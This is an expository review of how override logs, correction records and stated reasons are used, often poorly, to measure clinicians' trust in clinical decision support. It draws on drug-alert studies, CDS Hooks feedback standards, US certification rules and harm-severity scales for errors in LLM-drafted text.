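# Measuring clinician trust in clinical decision support through override and correction records

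## Clinical decision support, overrides, and the difference between trust and reliance

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician a warning, a recommendation or drafted text about a particular patient. Hospital record systems often log whether clinicians follow the advice, reject it or rewrite parts of the draft. For about two decades, researchers have studied these logs mainly to find out which warnings were worth showing. Some now use them to measure how much clinicians trust the software, which is harder to justify than it looks because a doctor can reject advice from a system she trusts or follow advice from one she doesn't.

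### Outputs and responses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some CDS as medical devices, uses the term broadly. Its current guidance to industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), repeats a list that includes alerts, reminders, order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for one condition), documentation templates and reference material. The definition above is narrower. It excludes reference material, for example, because such material is not about a particular patient and clinicians do not override it.

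Override research started with drug alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's other drugs and known allergies and displays an alert if a rule matches. Early versions used fixed rules and thresholds, and a human often had to settle the complicated cases, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of work on the subject.

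Risk scores give a number or a colour. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, 2022) describes CONCERN, a system in use at two Mass General Brigham hospitals. It estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate from nurses' notes and charting habits, and shows a green, yellow or red circle. A nurse who sees a red circle and changes nothing has not visibly refused anything, so it isn't obvious what would count as overriding a risk score.

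AI recommendations propose a course of action. In one FDA example, software suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now also draft visit notes and replies to patients' messages. The clinician should read and correct these drafts before signing or sending them.

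In an invented example, a 70-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes, already takes amiodarone to control the rhythm. His doctor orders warfarin, which slows blood clotting. An alert warns that amiodarone strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding, and advises against the combination. The doctor keeps the order, lowers the starting dose, books a clotting test for later that week, and picks "will monitor" from a list of reasons. The log records an *override*, meaning that the clinician is counted as having seen the advice and did not follow it. A few minutes later, she orders ibuprofen for his sore knee, and a second alert warns of bleeding. She cancels the order, which counts as an acceptance.

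Software that listened to a patient's visit drafts a note saying he takes amiodarone twice a day, when he takes it once. The doctor fixes the dose. She also cuts a long paragraph about his knee because she likes short notes. Both changes are *edits*, meaning changes a clinician makes to drafted text before signing or sending it, but only the dose change is a *correction*, an edit or override that repairs an error in the output. A count of changed words would give far more weight to the deleted knee paragraph than to the corrected dose.

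The warfarin override is also hard to interpret, because the log doesn't show why the doctor lowered the dose. She may have done so because of the warning, in which case she made good use of it, or she may have already known about the interaction and would have lowered the dose anyway.

Some systems offer further choices. *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulated setting for studying psychologists who work with AI, treats acceptance, override and deferral as the complete set of responses to advice. The override rate depends on how deferrals are counted. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about blood pressure treatment in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or about 60%, and clicked "remind me next visit" on another 182. Counting those deferrals as overrides would raise the rate to 74%.

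### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Most later work starts from a distinction between trust and reliance that comes from engineering psychology. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For CDS, this is the clinician's expectation that the system will help when she depends on it. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output.

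Lee and See described a chain of steps between attitude and action, taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system (for example, that its interaction warnings have mostly been right) shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See therefore advised against defining trust as a behaviour. An analyst who does so will mistake the effects of workload, or of the operator's confidence in her own skill, for the effects of trust.

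Some definitions of trust go beyond attitude to include willingness. The one Lee and See called the most widely accepted, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The framework behind Schwartz's study of CONCERN similarly includes willingness to act on a system's recommendations, along with confidence in them. Under these definitions, an override is closer evidence about trust because it bears on willingness. But a nurse can be willing to act on a red circle and be busy with another patient, and this gap between willingness and action causes most of the difficulty in interpreting override logs. Defining trust as an attitude is safer when studying these logs because it doesn't assume that overrides reveal trust.

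More trust is not always better. Lee and See opened with examples of harm from too much trust and from too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See called trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also wanted trust to be specific, so that a person's trust in one function reflects how well that function works. A doctor might reasonably trust a system's allergy warnings and discount its interaction warnings, but one override rate for the whole system would average the two.

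*Appropriate reliance* is the behavioural counterpart of calibrated trust. It means following outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Following a wrong output is *over-reliance*, and rejecting a right one is *under-reliance*. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. A doctor who accepts every output has an override rate of zero and a 90% success rate, but she has followed all ten errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, object to measures that count only agreement with the AI, because agreeing with an accurate system produces good results even when the user exercises no judgement.

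Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. The concept is sound and, I think, established well enough to use, but the studies tested it in conditions far from those on a hospital ward, with 20 of the 22 relying on novices.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' reliance on an AI system with whether its answers were correct. It counted a case as "trust" when the case received the highest of three reliance ranks. For the agentic version of the system, the rate of over-reliance, in which physicians favoured a wrong answer, was 23.9% (49 cases), and the rate of rejecting correct answers was 4.6% (5 cases). These rates aren't directly comparable because they have different bases, about 205 and 109 cases when calculated from the counts and percentages. The agentic version produced fewer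 errors of the two kinds combined than its non-agentic baseline, but the result described in the title as enhanced trust includes the 49 cases of over-reliance.

Work on CDS often describes two patterns of inappropriate reliance. *Alert fatigue* is declining attention to alerts after many irrelevant ones. The primer *Alert fatigue*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a study in which primary care clinicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs received more than 100 alerts a day. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA considered this bias more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. Alert fatigue raises the override rate and automation bias lowers it, and either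 can happen without a change in the quality of the advice.

### Why the records look like a measure of trust

Asking clinicians about trust is slow. Tun, Rahman and colleagues, in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (2025), reviewed 27 studies, 16 of which used qualitative methods such as interviews and focus groups. Schwartz's study is based on 17 interviews averaging 39 minutes each. Surveys reach more people but usually question them only once. In *Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, 42 of 62 primary care respondents said they trusted the system's output, but this does not show what any of them did with the next output.

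Override logs record what clinicians did, whereas questionnaires record what clinicians report about themselves. The software writes the entries automatically, so collecting them takes almost no extra work, and they accumulate every day for every clinician who uses the system. But the log doesn't record the clinician's reasoning. A nurse in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, told interviewers "I only trust AI 50%" and described working through the reasoning herself each time. If she then agrees with the system, her entry looks the same as that of a colleague who accepted the recommendation without reading it.

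Researchers infer trust from override logs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, found that 28 reported gains in self-reported trust or related attitudes and 11 reported changes in behaviour. It treats lower override rates as one sign that trust had led to appropriate decisions. A lower override rate can't establish this without some check on which outputs were right.

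*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) treats trust as an engineered property of a whole system, to be measured much as a laboratory calibrates an instrument. It assigns "trust metrics" to each layer. For the layer in which humans supervise the AI, the metrics are the average review time per case, the share of critical cases among those reaching a reviewer, and the Override Rate, defined as the proportion of AI outputs that a human reviewer modifies.

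That definition is broad. As worded, it counts the doctor's cut to the knee paragraph as much as her correction of the amiodarone dose, and it is unclear whether it counts an output she discards entirely. The framework also treats trust as a property of the system, not as the clinician's attitude, so it does not measure trust in Lee and See's sense. Zabolotnii and colleagues call the metrics a conceptual framework for later validation and leave acceptable thresholds to be worked out. The paper is a preprint, with some authors affiliated with a company, healthPrecision, and it reports no test of whether the Override Rate tracks trust under any definition.

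An older tradition uses the override rate to judge the quality of the alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes using overrides as training data for AI, traces override research to medication safety and notes that the field has used overrides to evaluate systems. According to AHRQ, the vast majority of alerts from order-entry systems are clinically inconsequential, and clinicians should ignore most of them. On this view, a high override rate (published figures range from 46% to 96%) is largely a sign of poor alerts, and the clinicians who reject them are behaving sensibly. The danger is that they also start ignoring the critical warnings.

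Researchers also use the override rate to measure alert fatigue, again with little validation. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue operationally, although override rate was among the most common metrics. The same figure is therefore used to measure distrust, fatigue and bad alert design, which need different remedies.

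The number of overrides alone is weak evidence of how much clinicians trusted the blood pressure alert. In 283 of the 742 overrides, the clinician's chosen reason was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". In another 188 the clinician planned to review the chart, and in 179 to discuss the matter with the patient. These three reasons account for almost nine in ten overrides, and they are equally consistent with taking the alert seriously and with picking the most convenient item on the list.

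*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports override rates, but no clinician accepted or rejected any of the diagnoses. The researchers had a language model generate diagnoses for 6,689 past cardiovascular cases and scored each diagnosis on the model's stated confidence, its similarity to the recorded diagnosis and its length. They counted a score below a threshold as an override. After they adjusted the weights and thresholds, the override rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29%, which they interpreted as evidence about clinician acceptance.

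Inferring trust from an override rate therefore requires first knowing what the system recorded, what reason the clinician gave, how serious the matter was, and whether the clinician was right. It also requires knowing the type of override or correction, and whether that type still means the same thing after the software changes.

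## What is recorded when a clinician overrides an output, and the reasons given

In the warfarin example, a typical record system creates a log entry when the alert fires and completes it when the doctor responds. The system stores her order, the lower dose and the clotting test in another part of the database. An analyst who reads only the alert log will see that she overrode a warning and picked "will monitor", but will have to match that entry to her orders to learn what she prescribed.

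### Interruptive and passive alerts

The warfarin warning is *interruptive*, meaning it blocks the screen until the doctor responds. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied such alerts at King Saud University Medical City in Riyadh, which has two hospitals. Every drug alert there was a "soft stop", which the doctor could continue past, unlike a hard stop. She could cancel the drug, modify the order, or override the alert without changing anything. If she overrode it, she had to pick an option from a drop-down menu, and a second prompt then invited her to type an explanation.

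The sequence of clicks can change the record. A doctor who lowers the warfarin dose in response to the alert has modified the order. If she dismisses the alert and lowers the dose on the ordering screen a few seconds later, the log may show an override, although the patient gets the same prescription.

A *passive* alert appears in a side panel or banner and lets the clinician keep working without clicking on anything. An analyst therefore has to infer an override from the fact that the alert was displayed and the order didn't change. Some clinicians counted this way will have read the advice and disagreed with it, and others will never have looked at it. With an interruptive alert, the analyst at least knows that the clinician dismissed it.

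Passive alerts can make up a large share of all alerts. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, counted alerts other than drug warnings at two US health systems between January 2019 and June 2022. About 26% of the 21.3 million alerts at Mass General Brigham were passive, compared with 58% of the 26.1 million at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Override rates calculated over all alerts would therefore not be directly comparable between the two systems.

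The same problem affects their figures for comments, and may exaggerate how much the two sites differ in clinicians' willingness to explain an override. Clinicians typed an override comment on 1.8% of alerts at Mass General Brigham and 0.9% at Vanderbilt. It is plausible that they left nearly all of these comments on interruptive alerts, because those alerts demand a response. If so, the rates for interruptive alerts alone are 2.5% and 2.1%, which removes most of the difference.

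One decision can also produce several overrides. A physician in Riyadh who prescribed 9 mg of warfarin by combining tablets of different strengths could get several duplicate-drug warnings. Such warnings made up almost 80% of the 4.4 million alerts that Alsaidan and colleagues counted between June 2015 and December 2017. On the wards, the system generated more than three alerts for every drug ordered. Physicians overrode 95.2% of all alerts, but the percentage of prescribing decisions in which they rejected advice could be quite different.

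### The fields of a usable record

To interpret an override later, an analyst needs at least seven pieces of information. The table fills them in for the warfarin example.

| Field | In the warfarin example | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output and its version | The text of the warning and the version of the rule behind it | An analyst can't tell whether two doctors overrode the same warning |
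| Patient context | Age, other drugs and latest clotting result at that moment | A reviewer can't judge whether the warning applied |
| User | The ordering doctor and her role | One doctor's habit can look like the habit of a whole department |
| Time | When the alert appeared and when she responded | An analyst can't put the alert, the response and the later orders in sequence |
| Response | She kept the order | There is no override to count |
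| Reason | "Will monitor" | A considered refusal looks the same as a reflex |
| Action finally taken | Warfarin at a lower dose, with a clotting test that week | A doctor who managed the risk looks the same as one who ignored it |

Hospital logs often lack some details of how a clinician responded to an alert. In the preprint *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.8 million primary care alerts at a New York health system. For more than 60% of them, the data did not show whether someone had overridden, removed, cancelled or only viewed the alert, so the researchers could not always distinguish a clinician's action from an automatic one by the software.

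When a hospital's decision support runs on another organisation's server, the record of the clinician's response has to be sent from one organisation to the other. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health data, has a standard for this arrangement called CDS Hooks. At set points in the clinician's work, known as *hooks*, the hospital's record system sends a request to the outside service. The service replies with *cards*, each containing information or a suggestion. The hospital's system can then use the standard's feedback channel to report what the clinician did with the cards.

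HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback*, part of the draft of version 3.0, allows two outcomes in a feedback message, "accepted" and "overridden". If the outcome is "accepted", the message must identify the suggestion the clinician took. If the message gives an override reason, it must contain a code from a list, a comment by the user, or both. Every message must include the time of the clinician's action. For the warfarin order, the message would contain "overridden", a code for "will monitor", possibly a comment such as "clotting test Thursday", and the time.

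That message has no separate field for the lower dose. It also allows only two outcomes, so deferrals and partly followed advice don't fit naturally. Detail can also be lost when a clinician accepts a suggestion. In *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request* (Strickland, 2021), an HL7 discussion thread, a developer described services that suggest a broad diagnostic category and leave the clinician to choose a specific code. The feedback message identified the suggestion but not the chosen code, so he asked for an optional field to record it.

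Vetter (2020) explained in *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion* that a record system can report a card as "overridden", with no reason, when the clinician looked at it and closed it without comment. A service that receives these reports can't tell how many of the clinicians disagreed with the card. The service also has to match each report to the card it sent, but HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksResponse* makes the card identifier for logging and feedback optional.

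Service developers do not seem to have demanded this information early on. Cardon (2019), in *Hook-response*, asked how a service could find out whether a clinician had applied its suggestion. Another participant in the discussion replied that CDS Hooks once had an analytics channel, but that HL7 had dropped it in 2018 because, he had heard, no services were using it. A later revision brought the channel back as feedback and, according to HL7's change log, also let a service suggest override reasons for the clinician to choose from. This is convenient because the service knows what its card was about, but it also means that the service can write the list of reasons for rejecting its own advice.

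The current official version of the CDS Hooks standard is 2.0.1. HL7's *CDS Hooks* describes version 3.0.0 as a pre-release for ballot. It includes a list of codes for reasons for not following advice, in HL7's *CodeSystem non adherence reason codes*. If hospitals adopted a common list, an analyst could compare reasons across sites without first mapping each site's reasons to a shared set.

### What US certification rules require

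In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying record systems. Certification is formally voluntary for developers, but clinicians and hospitals need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so the criteria shape what most products can do.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 criteria and revise seven. According to ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, one revision would end the "model card" requirements for AI, under which developers had to supply standard information about a tool. The final rule, known as HTI-5 and published on October 28, 2026, removes 14 criteria and revises seven. Its changes to decision support take effect on December 28, 2026.

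The final rule keeps a requirement for feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Systems can still use drug and allergy data for these interventions, so the criterion still covers interaction checking. The rule removes the duty to manage and document risks for predictive tools. It also removes the requirements to give users information about the source of predictive and evidence-based interventions.

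The rules therefore protect feedback on the older kind of alert, for which hospitals already have the most data. A hospital that wants comparable records for AI recommendations will probably have to ask for them when it buys the software. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) similarly advises providers to review their contracts, because many of the removed capabilities will now depend on those contracts.

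### Which responses count

Even with a complete log, researchers need a rule for which responses count as acting on an alert before they can calculate a rate. Viswanadham and colleagues, who studied whether responses differed by patients' race and sex, scored each alert 1 if it led to a "meaningful clinical action" (placing an order, documenting a diagnosis or opening an order set) and 0 if the clinician acknowledged, deferred or dismissed it. By this definition, clinicians acted on 14.65% of alerts.

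The remaining 85% should not be reported as an override rate, because the zeros include doctors who clicked "acknowledge" on an alert and then followed its advice by another route, as well as doctors who postponed the matter to a visit where they had time for it. Some of the ones are doubtful too, since a doctor who opens an order set, reads it and closes it has engaged with the advice but may have ordered nothing.

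The blood pressure alert in the previous section had an override rate of 60% or 74%, depending on how deferrals are counted. Under the New York rule, which scores both overrides and deferrals as 0, at most 319 of the 1,243 alerts (26%) count as having a meaningful action. Any acknowledgements among those 319 would lower the figure further. All of these figures are defensible summaries of the same clicks, but a reader who compared 60% at one hospital with 85% at another might conclude that the second hospital's clinicians trusted their system much less.

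The New York rule suits a hospital that wants to know whether an alert prompts treatment. It suits a study of trust less well, because it puts a clinician who has accepted a warning and is thinking about it in the same category as one who has rejected it. The data for such a study should keep acknowledgement, deferral and refusal separate, even if a summary later combines them.

### How lists of reasons are built

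The reason field might help distinguish these clinicians, but hospitals and vendors mostly write their own lists of reasons. In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, a report for AHRQ, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) found no standard or widely adopted set. An earlier taxonomy covered drug interaction alerts but not screening reminders, vaccines or other advice. Boxwala and colleagues wanted one that covered all of these, including advice that software gives directly to patients.

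Researchers developed a classification of override reasons by collecting reasons from 30 articles and obtaining another 150 from six organisations (three health systems, two developers of decision support and one vendor of record systems). They grouped the reasons into themes, interviewed four experts about the draft classification, and had eight team members sort the collected reasons into its categories. Six more people, including clinicians and patient representatives, then commented on a revised version. The resulting classification has six domains and 27 subdomains.

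| Domain | Subdomains | Reasons found in real systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The advice does not apply to the patient | 7 | "Patient is not pregnant"; "Received at outside facility"; "Patient tolerated before" |
| The advice came in an unsuitable context | 4 | "I have not yet seen the patient"; "I am not the attending physician"; "Snooze" |
| The recipient disagrees because of the evidence | 4 | "New evidence supports therapy of this type"; "Physician objection to guidelines" |
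| The recipient is concerned about health outcomes | 3 | "Benefit outweighs risk"; "Will monitor" |
| The advice does not fit the patient's preferences or values | 3 | "Cultural concerns"; "Anxiety/fear" |
| The advice is not convenient or feasible | 6 | "Cost concerns"; "Logistical concerns" |

Clinicians choose from a local menu of reasons and don't see these categories. An analyst assigns each reason to a subdomain, so that hospitals with differently worded menus can be compared. For the blood pressure alert, "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" fits a subdomain for clinicians who need more information, and the report itself gives "I need to review the chart" as an example of advice that comes at the wrong time. Both subdomains belong to the domain for unsuitable context, so on this reading at least 471 of the 742 overrides (63%) concerned the circumstances rather than the advice.

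Other assignments are less clear. The clinicians who planned to discuss the matter with the patient may have been short of time or expected the patient to object. Boxwala and colleagues tested the categories on free-text reasons from another study and discussed the cases where their codes differed, but they did not formally validate the categories. How often two analysts working separately would agree is unknown.

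Drug interaction alerts posed a particular problem for a general list of override reasons because they warn against something the doctor has already decided to do, whereas a screening reminder recommends something new. "Benefit outweighs risk" is a common response to drug alerts, where it means that the drug is worth the danger. In response to a reminder, it means that the patient is better off without the recommended test or treatment. Boxwala and colleagues deliberately included both meanings in one subdomain, so an analyst who wants to separate them has to record what each alert proposed.

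The taxonomy also has no separate category for errors in the output. One real menu included the option "Clinical info/calculation incorrect", which describes a possible fault and would matter a great deal to anyone counting corrections. Boxwala and colleagues grouped it with "Patient is not pregnant", under patients who do not meet the criteria for the advice. They did this deliberately, because they designed the taxonomy to classify the reasons people give and left the search for faults in the software or its data to a later step.

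Only one of the 27 subdomains mentions trust. It covers recipients who "do not agree with or trust the recommendation", so it groups doctors who doubt the software with doctors who read the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. Both examples from real menus, "Disagree with appropriateness score" and "Physician objection to guidelines", express disagreement. The report's example of distrust is about Covid-19 vaccines. A clinician who distrusts the software itself may have no menu option for saying so, so a low count in this subdomain is poor evidence that clinicians trust the software.

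### What clinicians enter

Alsaidan and colleagues report on 4,231,743 overrides at a hospital in Riyadh that required physicians to choose a reason from a menu. For 1,594,313 of them (37.7%), the entry was "No Overridden Reason Selected", which was one of the menu options. For another 1,835,154 (about 43%), it was "Physician Approved Override", which adds nothing to what the log already showed, that a physician had made the override.

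| Menu option | Overrides | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician Approved Override | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| No Overridden Reason Selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| Physician Clinical Judgement | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Physician Addressed | 125,788 | 3.0% |
| All other options and free text | 115,705 | 2.7% |

Even a careful physician could explain little by choosing from the menu. Apart from "Other" and the option for no reason, every item was a statement that a physician or pharmacist had approved, reviewed, judged or addressed something. None was a fact about the patient or an objection to the alert. A doctor who knew that her patient had taken both drugs together for years could record this only by typing it.

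Physicians entered text for only 13,461 overrides, about 0.3%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter, "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Roughly one override in a thousand therefore had a readable explanation. Some of these were useful. One doctor explained that the patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times, and so had received all the prescriptions that day. This is a good reason to override a duplicate-drug warning, but no option on the menu resembled it.

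Many of the overrides were appropriate even though the reasons given were poor. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 244, or 79%, appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most types of alert, so this percentage doesn't estimate the share for all 4.2 million overrides, most of which were of duplicate-drug warnings. The pharmacists approved 32 of 37 overrides of duplicate-drug warnings but only 16 of 37 overrides of new drug allergy warnings, a difference that would not have been visible from the menu reasons alone.

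Many of the real comments clinicians write are not reasons for refusing an alert. Rubins and colleagues classified a random sample of 100 override comments and 100 comments left through a separate feedback link. They classed 22% as clinical exceptions or other reasons to override, such as "Patient discharging today". In another 10%, the clinician accepted the alert or supplied the requested information ("Will send text", "I understand"). Other clinicians pointed to a broken rule or complained that the alert had gone to the wrong person.

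The feedback link comes closer than anything else in these records to measuring clinicians' attitudes, because it lets them rate an alert by clicking on a smiling, neutral or frowning face. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians did so for 0.03% of alerts, and 59% of the faces were frowning. Clinicians who click are unlikely to be typical, so a hospital can use their ratings to spot a problem but not to judge how its staff as a whole regard the system.

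### Checking stated intentions against later orders

A better menu produces more informative answers, but they may still not be accurate. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a 326-bed hospital in Medina, where physicians saw 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020 and overrode 6,551 (92%). After the investigators grouped the reasons by theme, the most common were "will monitor as recommended" (33%), "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%) and "the patient has already tolerated the combination" (26%). Physicians gave no reason for 13%.

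These are real clinical reasons, and Alanazi and colleagues read them as a sign that physicians were ready to deal with the consequences of the interactions, but the records support a weaker conclusion. "Will monitor" describes a future action, and a doctor can pick it because she plans to monitor the patient or because it is near the top of the list and closes the window. The AHRQ taxonomy doesn't separate these cases either, since it puts "Will monitor" in a subdomain for people who have acted to reduce a risk or plan to. Alanazi and colleagues did not investigate what happened to the patients.

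An analyst can partly check the reason given for an override against the patient's other orders. For warfarin and amiodarone, the analyst could look for a clotting test within, say, a week of the override. If the reason is "will adjust the dose", the analyst could look for a dose below the one in the original order, and if it is "has already tolerated the combination", for an earlier period when the patient took both drugs. Each reason needs its own test and time limit, which someone with clinical knowledge should set before looking at the results.

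The check can be wrong in both directions. If a patient has the test at an outside laboratory, it will be missing from the hospital's record and an honest doctor will look careless. If the ward tests every patient on warfarin twice a week, the order will appear whatever the doctor intended. Finding the test also doesn't prove that the alert prompted it. To judge that, an analyst would need to know how often doctors order the same test when no alert appears.

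Such a check could change the main result for the Medina hospital. Two of the reasons end with "as recommended", and together they account for 3,949 overrides. If an override means not doing what the output advises, then physicians who did monitor their patients or adjust the doses as the alerts recommended were wrongly counted as overriding them. Removing all 3,949 would leave 2,602 overrides and lower the rate from 92% to 37%. If none of these physicians did what they said, the rate would stay at 92%.

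## Grading overrides by severity

An unweighted override rate counts a dismissed duplicate-drug warning the same as a dismissed warning about a drug combination that can stop the heart. Researchers grade overrides by severity to distinguish such cases, but "severity" can mean the tier the system gives its alert, the harm an error in the system's output could cause, or the harm the patient suffered.

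| What the grade describes | Who assigns it | When | On what evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tier of the alert | The supplier of the drug database, often with a hospital committee | Before anyone orders the drugs | Published evidence about the drugs in general |
| Potential harm of an error in the output | A clinician who reviews the output | After the system has produced it | The output, compared with the patient's record or an expert's answer |
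| Harm to the patient | Staff who report or investigate the error | After the event | The patient's condition and treatment afterwards |

The drafted note that doubled the patient's amiodarone dose would get a different answer in each row. No alert fired, so the error has no tier. A reviewer might grade its potential harm as high, since too much of this heart drug can be dangerous. The doctor fixed the dose before signing, so the patient suffered no harm. A single "severity" column could hold any of these answers.

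### The tier of the alert

University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, buys a drug database that sorts interactions into eight categories. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of the hospital's own physicians and pharmacists reviews the three most serious categories and sorts them again into "very severe", "severe" and "other". The remaining five go straight into "other". *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar arrangement with three levels at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals.

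| Tier | Leuven | Boston |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | "Very severe": the doctor must type a reason and confirm it with a password | Level 1, life-threatening: the doctor must discontinue the interacting drug to proceed |
| Middle | "Severe": a pop-up that she does not need to override | Level 2, likely to cause serious injury: she cancels the order or picks an override reason |
| Bottom | "Other": an information bar she can consult | Level 3, possibly undesirable but less serious: an alert that does not interrupt her |

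The tier also determines what the doctor can do, and therefore what the log can contain. In Boston the override rate for the top tier should be zero, whatever doctors think of the warnings, because the software prevents them from continuing. In Leuven the middle tier has no meaningful override rate, because a doctor can close the pop-up without overriding anything. Comparing how often doctors at the two sites override "the most severe alerts" would mostly measure these rules.

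### The harm an error could cause

Text drafted by a language model has no severity tier, so a reviewer has to read it and judge what would happen if a clinician relied on its mistakes. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) separates scales for observed harm, such as those of AHRQ and the World Health Organization (WHO), from methods that score potential harm when the outcome is unknown. Researchers often reword a scale of observed harm for this purpose.

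In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, now an old model, summarise 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Two reviewers checked each summary for errors, and a senior physician then graded every error from 0 to 7 on AHRQ's scale. The levels were no potential for harm (0), distress or inconvenience (1), additional treatment (2), temporary harm (3), permanent harm (4), lifelong injury or disfigurement (5), severe permanent harm (6) and death (7).

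The average grade was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. The worst, at 6, was a summary that attributed the patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. GPT-4 made up the stroke because removing identifying details had left a gap in the note, so the same mistake would be less likely in a live record. The other two errors, both graded 4, were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for stroke, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

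The average severity is a poor guide to safety here because it mixes a few dangerous errors with many trivial ones. The number of serious errors, three in 100 summaries, is easier to interpret. The grades are also uncertain, since the definitions of levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong bodily or psychological injury, and one physician did all the grading.

The WHO scale has five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used it to grade harmful next steps that researchers had put in the case information given to language models. They labelled 259 of these steps and judged 13 harmless. Under the WHO definition, "death" means that, on the balance of probabilities, the incident caused the death or brought it forward. This suits an investigator reviewing a real death, but the clinicians in this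 study had no incident to review and had to imagine a patient and guess the outcome.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) combined the WHO levels with a scale of appropriateness, which compares a treatment's expected benefit with its harm. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases based on real questions from physicians to specialists. The ratings covered harm from inappropriate actions and from leaving out something the patient needed. AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases.

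More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This makes dangerous AI errors hard to find in override records, because a clinician can't override advice that the system never gave. If she notices that a drafted note is missing something, she may add it and leave an edit in the record, but an omission she doesn't notice will leave no entry.

### The harm the patient suffered

The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body, publishes a widely cited index that grades medication errors by outcome. The current version (NCC MERP, 2022) has nine categories in four bands.

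| Category | Band | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | No error | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | Error, no harm | The error did not reach the patient |
| C | Error, no harm | It reached the patient but caused no harm |
| D | Error, no harm | It reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | Error, harm | It may have contributed to temporary harm that required treatment |
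| F | Error, harm | It may have contributed to temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Error, harm | It may have contributed to permanent harm |
| H | Error, harm | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | Error, death | It may have contributed to the patient's death |

Staff can choose a category by answering NCC MERP's yes-or-no questions, such as whether an error occurred, whether it reached the patient and whether any harm was temporary. A justified override is not an error, so the index has no category for it. The harm categories apply only after someone decides that the clinician or the software made a mistake.

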